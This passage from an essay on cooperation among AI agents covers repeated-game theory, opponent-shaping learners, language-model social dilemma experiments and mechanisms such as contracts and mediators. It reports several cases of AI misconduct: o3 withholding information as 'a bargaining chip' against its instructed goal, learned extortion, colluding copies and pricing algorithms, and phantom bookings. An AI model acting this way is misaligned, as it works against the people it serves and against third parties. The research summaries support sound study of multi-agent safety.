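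In practice, players often cooperate for most of a game even when they know when it will end. Everyone in Axelrod's first tournament knew that matches lasted 200 rounds, yet the nice programs cooperated with each other nearly throughout. The runner-up scored 600 against tit-for-tat's 595, which is the result of 198 rounds of cooperation followed by two in which the runner-up defected. It gained 2 points in round 199 and lost them in round 200, when tit-for-tat retaliated. Defecting only in round 200 would have given it 602.

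Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small doubt about the partner can sustain cooperation for a long time. Suppose each player thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is committed to permanent retaliation, even where this is against its interest. With *k* rounds left, a player that defects gets at most 5 now and 1 in each later round, or *k* + 4. If it cooperates until its partner defects, it gets 3*k* from a committed partner and at least *k* − 1 from any other. Cooperating is certainly better if

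0.01 × 3*k* + 0.99 × (*k* − 1) > *k* + 4

which holds from *k* = 250 upwards. In a game of 1,000 rounds, two selfish players can therefore cooperate for roughly the first 750. Unfortunately this does not make prediction any easier, because other assumptions about what the partner might be committed to can support almost any other outcome.

An uncertain end helps cooperation only if it is unlikely to come soon. In Glynatsi and Knight's tournaments with random endings, strategies that mostly defect dominated once the chance of stopping after each round reached about 10%. That corresponds to a δ of 0.9, well above both thresholds. This is probably because the thresholds apply to play against a partner that is sure to retaliate, while a random field includes many programs that can be exploited.

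### Mistakes

Two tit-for-tat players can recover from a mistaken defection only through another mistake. Suppose each player makes the opposite of its intended move with the same small probability *e* per round. After one mistaken defection, the victim retaliates while the other player cooperates, and they keep swapping these roles until another mistake occurs. Each gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until another mistake restarts the alternation.

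The long-run average follows from how often the pair moves between these patterns. It leaves mutual cooperation with probability of about 2*e* per round, because either player can slip, and leaves mutual defection at the same rate. It leaves alternation for each of the other two patterns at a rate of about *e*. For these movements to balance, the pair must spend twice as long alternating as in either of the other patterns, so the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average payoff is

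¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

instead of 3, which is no better than if both had chosen at random. The error rate cancels out, so rarer mistakes only delay the decline. At 1% per move, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes ignoring a defection. If it forgives one defection in three, a mistake leads on average to three rounds in which one side defects before both cooperate again. With 1% errors, the average payoff stays at about 2.97. One in three is the most it can safely forgive. A defector gains 2 points from a single defection and loses 3 if the other side retaliates in the next round, so if retaliation follows only two times in three, even a perfectly patient defector just breaks even. With less patient partners it must forgive less often, and at a δ of 2/3 it cannot safely forgive at all.

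Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. If two players use it and one defects by mistake, that player receives 5 and keeps defecting, while the other receives 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Recovery takes only two rounds and doesn't depend on chance, but the strategy is easier to exploit. A permanent defector playing against it alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1. These average 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, the defector does slightly better at any δ below 1.

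Knight and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes on the programs from Axelrod's second tournament by reversing 1% of moves. The overall cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. They add that the test is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had known that mistakes would happen.

### Hidden actions and large groups

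Retaliation also requires players to know who defected. Often they see only a result that several of them influenced, as when shared software fails and any contributor could have been careless. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that the folk theorem can still hold if, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same statistical pattern of visible results as a deviation by the other. The players can then work out over time whom to punish. If the patterns are identical, they may have to punish everyone or nobody.

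Punishing everyone for one member's defection does much more harm as groups grow. Suppose all members of a group cooperate until anybody defects, and each defects by mistake in 1% of rounds. A pair gets through a round without a mistake 98% of the time, but a group of a hundred does so only 37% of the time, so its cooperation would probably end in the first round.

Retaliating only against the culprit is less destructive, but in a large population the victim may not meet the culprit again for a long time. Suppose an agent meets one of a hundred possible partners at random in each round and has a δ of 0.99. The next meeting with the same partner is on average a hundred rounds away, and the effective δ between the two meetings is just under 0.50. Even permanent retaliation by the victim would then fail to deter a defection. Other agents could retaliate on the victim's behalf if they learned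 of the defection, but someone usually has to set up a system of records to inform them.

### What AI agents would need

Repeated play can sustain cooperation among AI agents only if their deployment gives them lasting identities, a good chance of meeting again, a way to observe each other's conduct, and no known end to their dealings. People who deal with each other regularly often meet these conditions without trying. Copying software, resetting it to an earlier state, or running an instance for only a single task can undermine them.

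Identity matters because retaliation has to reach the agent that defected. An operator can replace an agent that has a bad record with a fresh copy under a new name, and partners that cannot tell copies apart may punish one for what another did. Punishing the wrong copy does not matter if every copy serves the same operator's long-term profit, because retaliation against any of them then hurts the operator, who is the real player. Copies that recognise each other can also collude. Glynatsi and Knight describe a 2004 tournament in which a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that recognised each other and worked together to raise one member's score. The team's programs took the top three places. An agent that loses its memory in a reset cannot know whom to punish. Tit-for-tat needs only each partner's last move, so a log outside the model would be enough, provided that the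 agent reads it.

Even short-lived instances may have a future worth protecting, because two agents that exchange dozens of messages on a task could easily exceed a threshold of two or three expected rounds. Whether an agent values the relationship after the task ends depends on its goal. If it cares only about the reward for the present task, its δ for everything afterwards is zero, even if the same two companies' agents meet every day. If it cares about its operator's results over the year, later instances can continue the relationship, as long as they inherit the records. Running many copies makes it more likely that the same two models will meet again, but without shared records they can't take earlier meetings into account.

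Agents can easily observe each other's conduct when they act in a shared, logged workspace, but it is hard when each sees only the other's report of what it did. A false report then has the same effect as a mistaken move. Resetting an agent erases what it observed, unless the log survives. Copies may add to the difficulty by making the same mistake at the same time. If two copies that play tit-for-tat both misread a situation and defect in the same round, they will keep defecting until one of them cooperates by mistake. Two copies that play win-stay, lose-shift would cooperate again in the next round.

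The requirement that the game have no known end is probably the hardest to meet. An instance with a deadline or a fixed budget of steps often knows roughly when it will stop. A scheduled reset has the same effect, because agents cannot retaliate after it for what happened before. In a long task, Fudenberg and Maskin's small doubt about whether a partner is purely selfish could still support cooperation, but copying may remove that doubt. An agent that knows it is purely selfish and that its partner is an exact copy has no reason to think the partner is any different. Backward induction then applies in full, unless the agents accept the disputed argument that a copy's choice will match their own.

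## Learning agents and language models in social dilemmas

The folk theorem allows both lasting cooperation and permanent defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it does not predict which one trained agents will reach. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of agent. Some learn a game from scratch by reinforcement learning, shifting their behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. Others are language models, which already have dispositions from earlier training and have probably been trained on text about the games.

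### Why independent learners defect

A reinforcement learner usually treats everything outside itself, including other agents, as a fixed environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and Wołczyk, 2025) points out that the standard theory rests on this assumption, which fails when the other agents are learning too.

Suppose two such learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and both start by moving at random. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating pays 3*q* on average and defecting pays 5*q* + (1 − *q*), which is *q* + 1 more. The partner's random moves do not depend on earlier rounds, so it does not retaliate, and the learner defects more often. Its partner does the same. As *q* falls, the gain from defecting shrinks, but it never drops below 1. Either agent could in principle learn to reward cooperation,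 but by then its partner cooperates too rarely to give it many chances to do so.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of independent learners in an iterated prisoner's dilemma where each player receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant defection. The discount factor was 0.96, far above the 1/2 needed for the threat of permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation under those payoffs. The incentives would therefore have supported cooperation, but the agents failed to reach it because of how they learned.

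### Shaping the opponent's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called LOLA, which drops the assumption that the opponent stands still. A LOLA agent estimates how well it will do after the opponent's next learning step, and takes into account that its own policy affects that step. Later work calls this opponent shaping. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected payoffs, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the rates at which a quantity changes with θ₁ and θ₂. Agent 1's update is

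θ₁ ← θ₁ + α[∇₁*V*₁ + η(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂]

where α is its own step size and η is the step size it assumes for its opponent. An ordinary learner uses only ∇₁*V*₁, the direct effect of its policy on its payoff. In the added term, ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ is the effect of agent 1's policy on the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∇₂*V*₁ is what a change in agent 2 is worth to agent 1.

A small example shows how this can produce reciprocity. Suppose agent 2 cooperates at random in half of all rounds. Agent 1 always defects after a defection and cooperates with probability *k* after a cooperation, and *k* starts at 0. With the usual payoffs, raising *k* directly lowers agent 1's average payoff at a rate of 0.75. An ordinary learner therefore leaves *k* at 0, and agent 2, which gets nothing in return for cooperating, learns to defect. But raising *k* also increases agent 2's gain from cooperating more, at a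 rate of 3, and agent 2's extra cooperation raises agent 1's payoff at a rate of 4. The added term is therefore 12η, which outweighs the direct loss if η is above 1/16. Once *k* passes 1/3, agent 2 earns more by cooperating more.

In the experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it got −1.28 and its opponent got −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, and the one that switched to LOLA gained more. Foerster and colleagues also tried a game in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took every coin they could reach, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA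 agents took were their own colour.

These results depended on each agent having unusual access to its opponent's parameters. When LOLA agents had to estimate the parameters from the opponent's behaviour, the share of the coins they collected that were their own colour fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% that indiscriminate collecting would give. LOLA agents also use a formula that treats the opponent as an ordinary learner, even when the opponent uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each assumes that it can shape the other without adapting in turn.

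### Training against varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google have since obtained cooperation from selfish learners without building opponent shaping into the update (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). They trained agents on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed program with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent could infer which kind of opponent it faced only from the moves.

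Weis and colleagues used two learning methods, a standard one (A2C) and a new one that simulates the next 15 rounds before each move. Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other. The agents defected when the experimenters either removed the fixed programs from the pool or kept them but gave the agents a description of each opponent at the start.

To explain this, Weis and colleagues split the training into three stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed programs, and it learned to recognise its opponent within a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, cooperating just enough that an adaptable partner does best by cooperating more, while the extorter keeps the larger share. Finally, they let two extorters play each other. Each pressured the other to cooperate and adapted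 to the other's pressure during the game, and further training reinforced this change until both mostly cooperated.

This would explain both failures. An agent that has not met varied opponents, or that knows its opponent from the start, has no need to adapt during a game, so other agents can't profit from extorting it and no pressure towards cooperation develops. The last step was less reliable with A2C. Depending on the random seed, some pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation but later went back to defecting.

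The result covers a single game and very small networks, with 128 hidden units. VentureBeat reported it as a way to train agents based on language models, which Weis and colleagues did not test. They argue that large models should respond similarly, because such models already adapt to their context and train on varied data. The game's fixed length is one reason to doubt this. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as though the game had no end, but a language model could count the rounds, and backward induction would then give it a reason to defect.

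Whether this cooperation is designed depends on why someone chose the opponents. Weis and colleagues chose the mixture to produce cooperation, so it is designed by the definition used here, even though no reward favoured the group and none of the fixed programs offered a good example of cooperation. If a company trained an agent on varied partners only to make it robust, and the agent began to cooperate, that cooperation would be emergent. Alexander Meulemans, who worked on the study, told VentureBeat that developers may move from writing individual interaction rules to overseeing training environments.

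That would be a weaker kind of design than a traffic law or RSS, whose assumptions a designer can list and check. A designer who relies on a training pool knows only that a certain mixture worked in the cases tested, so they have to test the finished agents much as if their cooperation had emerged by accident.

### Language models that reason

Language models do not start with random moves, and many cooperate in their first game. Early tests showed that the wording of the prompt affects cooperation. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share an exhaustible resource. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* notes that the agents managed the resource more sustainably when prompts gave them an explicit norm, such as considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

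In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked whether models cooperate less when they reason before answering. Their main test was a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common fund, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, so each player always ends up with more by keeping them. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does.

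Li and Shirado compared models from four companies with their reasoning counterparts and ran each game 100 times. The figures below are the number of times each model cooperated.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 95 | 96 |
| **o1 (reasoning)** | 16 | 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 96 | 100 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning)** | 3 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 3 | 23 |
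| **DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 100 | 99 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking** | 96 | 93 |

In every pair, the reasoning version cooperated less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games. But the size of the effect varies greatly. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, while Claude almost always cooperated even with it, so some other part of training must matter at least as much.

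Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone, because two versions of a model may differ in more than reasoning. When they made it write out its reasoning in 15 steps before choosing, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by more than half. In one example, the last step the model listed was ensuring self-interest, although the prompt had not told it to pursue that.

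Groups with more reasoning models also did worse over time. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

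Reasoning also made o1 less likely to enforce cooperation. In a game where a model could pay to fine a player who had taken points from someone else, GPT-4o imposed the fine in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. This matters because retaliation sustains cooperation in repeated play. However, some other reasoning models punished more in certain games.

Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's quick answers generous, while reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from research on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The first claim is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence for the second. A simpler explanation is that a model that works through a one-round public goods game arrives at the textbook answer, which is to keep its points. That answer isn't a reasoning mistake, but it is a problem for designers, because a group of agents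 that all keep their points ends up with half of what it could have had.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests models in an environment that is not a social dilemma, so the textbook answer does not justify their failures. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds, each with two tasks at a time. Every task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold, and a public directory lists who holds what. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, so it neither loses nor gains anything by helping, and each agent is prompted to maximize the whole group's revenue. A simple program that always requests the information it needs, sends what others request and submits its tasks completes about 204 tasks.

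A group may fall short because its agents request the wrong things and fail to submit finished tasks, or because they do not send what others request. To separate these causes, the experimenters automated each side of the exchange in turn. With automatic requests, the system requests every missing piece from every agent that holds it, and the agents only have to send information and submit tasks. With automatic sending, the system fulfils every request truthfully, so any remaining shortfall must come from poor requests or missed submissions. The table gives the results for both conditions and for two remedies, as percentages of the 204 tasks.

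| Model | No help | Automatic requests | Automatic sending | Explicit protocol | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
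| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

The evidence of unwillingness is strongest for o3. It did the work almost perfectly when the system sent information on its behalf, but automatic requests did not help it at all. The agents also wrote private notes before acting, and 39% of o3's notes explicitly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One of o3's notes described a piece of data as "a great bargaining chip", though the environment had no market. Such notes may rationalise a choice instead of causing it, as the study acknowledges, but here they are consistent with o3's behaviour. Withholding does not explain the whole shortfall, because with automatic requests o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all the information.

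The study draws the same conclusion about o3-mini, but less convincingly. Without help, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Automating the requests then cut its output from 50% to 17%, which is strange if automation only removed mistakes in asking. Messages per completed task also rose from about 4 to 23, so the model may have lost track of the requests. The test can separate inability from unwillingness only if automating one side of the exchange doesn't make the other side harder.

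The explicit protocol added three instructions to the prompt: request all the information you need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as you can. It roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's to 82% of the maximum. The bonus, which paid an agent $1,000 for each piece of information it shared, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, but only to 49% of the maximum. According to the study, protocols help models that lack competence, and bonuses help uncooperative ones. The results fit this only loosely, since GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which the study classes as uncooperative, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol can address both problems because it also tells agents to send information.

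As a third remedy, the experimenters hid the other agents' revenues, in case comparing revenues made the agents competitive. Most models improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks. The change also deleted each agent's record of its own notes, so it is hard to say which part helped or hurt.

Total output across the eight models had almost no correlation with general capability (*r* = 0.16), so the data do not support the title's suggestion that capability makes models less cooperative. But a sample of eight could easily hide a moderate relationship in either direction. The safer conclusion is that telling models to cooperate does not guarantee that they will, even when they lose nothing by obeying. For models like o3, a designer would have to spell out the steps, pay for sharing, or let software send the information.

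### Letting agents talk

Letting agents communicate is a simpler remedy than a bonus or a new training method. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different language models play a four-player stag hunt. Without communication, they never hunted stag. When each could first send a non-binding one-word message, they hunted stag 96.7% of the time. Groups made up of two pairs of models, each pair from the same family, hunted stag 52.2% of the time without communication and 100% of the time with the one-word messages.

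In a stag hunt, however, an agent that expects the others to hunt stag has a reason to join them, whereas in a social dilemma a promise to cooperate gives the listener no reason to do the same. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. When the shared fund multiplied contributions by 1.6, communication raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128. Agents that announced their good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment.

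When the fund multiplied contributions by 4, communication raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 458 to 480. This multiplier also removes the dilemma, though Madmoun and Lahlou present it as raising the stakes. With four players, each contributed token returns one token to the contributor, compared with 0.4 at a multiplier of 1.6, so players lose nothing by contributing. Their results therefore support communication where agents need to know each other's plans, but give little reason to expect that talk alone will overcome an incentive to defect.

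### Prompts and artificial games

These figures may not measure a stable disposition. Li and Shirado described the payoffs in their prompts but did not give the model a goal, and they told it that the preferable strategy and any future interaction were uncertain. A model might have treated the exercise as a test of kindness and cooperated, or as a test of game theory and defected. They also found that o1 cooperated more when the players started with more points, though this does not change the logic of the game.

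Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment shows how sensitive agents can be to prompts. They tried to teach cooperation by having agents play a series of simpler games. After each game, another model wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the next prompt. Agents with these lessons earned 154 tokens in the final game, compared with 212 for agents that had played no earlier games. Several of the early games were prisoner's dilemmas of only three rounds, and the agents applied the lesson that cooperation is futile to a ten-round game where cooperating could have earned them more. When bland advice such as "consider your options carefully" replaced the lessons, earnings rose to 251. Two deployments of the same model could differ just as much because their operators wrote different instructions.

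The games are also unlike most work that agents do. Agents choose between two labelled options using a table of points, so they have nothing to negotiate, and the same table probably appears many times in a model's training data. Li and Shirado did not tell their models that the game would repeat, partly because the training data might have included advice to cooperate in repeated games. In an office task, an agent may not notice that it faces a dilemma at all, and it may be able to help or harm others in ways that aren't listed for it. The information-sharing environment is closer to such work, and the models differed widely there too.

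All the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Comparisons within a single model are more likely to still hold. Reasoning steps, a short protocol and a few sentences of advice each substantially changed how often the same model cooperated. Someone who wants to rely on a model's cooperation should therefore test it with the prompt, reasoning setting and partners it will have in use.

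### Training that leaves out other agents

If dispositions are this fragile, the way developers train models may be the cause. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue this in the position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They call the dominant approach solipsistic because it assumes that the world does not react to the system, that conditions in use will match those in training, and that other agents are only patterns to predict. A model learns from a fixed body of text and then from a frozen reward model, and developers evaluate it on fixed benchmarks. None of these adapts to what the model does.

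Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other programs respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues imagine booking agents that make phantom reservations to get as many confirmed seats as possible for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants even though each agent performed well by its own measure. The harder a system exploits a regularity in past data, the faster others adapt and the sooner the regularity disappears. The naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma show this on a small scale, because each improves its reply to a partner that has already changed.

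Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly capable system could not predict how others will adapt, because a new system creates situations for which no data exist, people change their behaviour when they know someone is predicting it, and there are too many possible joint responses to model. They add that even perfect prediction would not make it legitimate to impose an outcome on people who had no say in it. The argument about data seems too strong as a general claim, because LOLA agents changed the outcome of a simple game by predicting only one learning step ahead.

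Trivedi and colleagues also consider the objection that competition will favour cooperative systems without any special design. They reply that selection produces cooperation only where partners meet repeatedly and can identify and punish each other, and that AI is often deployed where these conditions don't hold. Cooperation in repeated games requires the same conditions. They also point to pricing algorithms, which have learned to cooperate with each other at customers' expense.

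Another objection is that many interacting agents can fail in more ways than a single well-aligned system. Proponents reply that the single system would still have to act among people, institutions and other programs, so the only choice is whether to prepare for this interaction before deployment. This is a persuasive argument for testing, but it does not show that training on interaction would make the system safer.

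*Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its title than the evidence from language models supports. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated well, although developers had presumably trained them mostly without other agents. Such training therefore does not rule out cooperation, but it leaves cooperation dependent on the dispositions it happens to produce. According to the paper, this is hard to fix partly because ordinary training needs a stable standard of a good answer, whereas a good move towards another agent depends on who that agent is and what it wants. Training for interaction is not safe by default either, since OpenAI believes that its subagent training contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

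Trivedi and colleagues want developers to evaluate systems with partners that adapt to them, using tests standardised enough for scores to be compared. They think no existing test meets all the requirements. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, for example, typically use scripted partners. Multi-agent testbeds come closer because they let a system interact with a population of agents. Trivedi and colleagues also want designers to treat institutions, such as rules for bidding and reputation, as part of the system they build, so that cooperating is each agent's best choice whatever it learned in training.

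## Mediators, contracts and reputation between self-interested agents

A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents can write the marketplace's rules, but it cannot choose the goals of the agents that trade there. If two selfish agents meet once in a prisoner's dilemma, both will probably defect. The company can still add a cooperation mechanism that changes what each agent gains from its choices.

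### Contracts and mediators

The simplest mechanism is a contract under which an agent that defects against a cooperator pays it an amount *t*. With the usual payoffs, the game becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | *t*, 5 − *t* |
| **Defect** | 5 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 > 5 − *t*, so *t* must be above 2. If the partner defects, cooperating yields *t* instead of 1, so *t* must be above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant. A fine has the same threshold, but it reduces the two agents' combined points, while the contract only moves points between them. The agents also have a reason to sign if the contract binds only when both accept it, because an agent that signs gets 3 if its partner signs too and loses nothing if its partner refuses.

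A mediator is a third party that offers to play on the agents' behalf. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe it as a reliable entity that behaves in a way specified in advance but cannot force anyone to use it. They developed the idea further in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent's own payoffs are then:

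| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates directly | Partner defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect directly** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates. Unlike an agent that simply cooperates, an agent that delegates cannot end up with the sucker's payoff. Monderer and Tennenholtz were particularly interested in arrangements that no group of players has a reason to leave together. Two agents who both defect would gain by switching to cooperation together. Mutual delegation gives them no such reason to switch, because no outcome gives the pair more than 6 in total, so they cannot both get more than 3.

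### Reputation and readable programs

Reputation lets agents retaliate on behalf of others. If every later partner can see a defector's record, they can start retaliating in the next round, even if the defector never meets its victim again. A discount factor of 1/2 is then enough to sustain cooperation, as it is with a single partner that retaliates permanently.

An agent that punishes a known defector by defecting gets a defection on its own record, so its next partner may punish it in turn. A rule known as standing solves this in principle, because an agent loses its good reputation only if it defects against a partner that still has one. But to apply the rule, an agent has to know how its partner's past partners had behaved, and how their partners had behaved before that.

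Software agents could also show each other their code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players that each submit a program that can read the other's program as a file. One such program cooperates if the two files are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 each in a single round. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minimax payoff, which makes the result a folk theorem for games played once.

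Cooperation that depends on programs comparing their text would end if one file had an extra blank line. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria very brittle. They study programs that simulate their opponent instead, so that two programs that act alike receive the same treatment. For example, a program could cooperate 5% of the time and otherwise simulate its partner and copy the result. The 5% prevents two such programs from simulating each other endlessly, and a partner that always defects gets an average payoff of only 1.2 against it.

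### A theorem about four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., ICML 2026) compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracting, first in theory and then with language models. It shows that if a one-round game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to one of its Nash equilibria, the players can get that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium under mediation or contracting. The same is true of repetition and reputation if another round is likely enough.

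The prisoner's dilemma meets the premise because both players prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. The theorem does not apply to games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. It also does not apply to an outcome that benefits the group but leaves one member worse off than before, unless the group first finds a way to compensate that member.

The equilibrium in the theorem is subgame perfect, meaning the strategies remain best replies from every point in the game onwards, so players would carry out their threats. In the proof, everyone follows a plan and returns to the original Nash equilibrium if anyone departs from it. With contracts and mediators, the players also have to agree on the terms. In the proof, each player proposes the same good contract, approves no other, and plays the original equilibrium if a different one wins. For reputation, the proof uses the standing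 rule and therefore requires the full record. If agents see only their partners' own past rounds, the result weakens to an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats nobody would want to carry out.

Like the folk theorem, this theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. The dilemmas tested also have an equilibrium in which everyone rejects every contract and always defects.

### What the language models did

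Tewolde and colleagues tested six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and did not name the games. The agents played in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

The five games were a stag hunt and four social dilemmas. The prisoner's dilemma used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The public goods game had three players. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to go just below the other until both name 2.

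Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw up to three past rounds. One version of reputation showed only the partner's own record, while the other also showed the records of the partner's past partners. Under mediation and contracting, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, all agents voted, and they played under the winning proposal. Contracts took effect only if every player accepted, because earlier work had shown that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

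The table gives average payoffs in the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| **Reputation, own record** | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
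| **Reputation, extended record** | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| **Contracting** | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Li and Shirado had found much more cooperation from models that did not reason, but they had not told their models to maximise points.

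Contracting had the highest mean, but it barely beat mediation in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. Contracting had a large lead in the public goods game, where the other mechanisms recovered less than half of the possible gain. With three players, an agent that defects to punish one partner also hurts the other, whereas a contract can charge only the defector.

In the stag hunt, which the means exclude, the ranking was almost reversed. The average payoff was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation and 4.33 with contracting, compared with 5 when everyone hunts stag. This makes sense because a hunter needs only a reason to expect its partner to join, and a record of past hunts provides one, so there is little need for a contract. GPT-4o did only slightly better with contracts than without, and Qwen3 did no better.

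The averages also combine models that fared very differently. Under contracting, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than the 1 it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. An agent can get more than 1 only at the expense of others, either by exploiting them or through the payments in a contract. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. A mechanism can therefore raise the total and still leave the user of a weaker or more generous agent with a poor deal.

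### Selection among models

The means above give all six models equal weight, but users would probably abandon models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. At each step, they multiplied each model's share of the population by exp(0.1 × its current payoff), then rescaled the shares to add up to 1.

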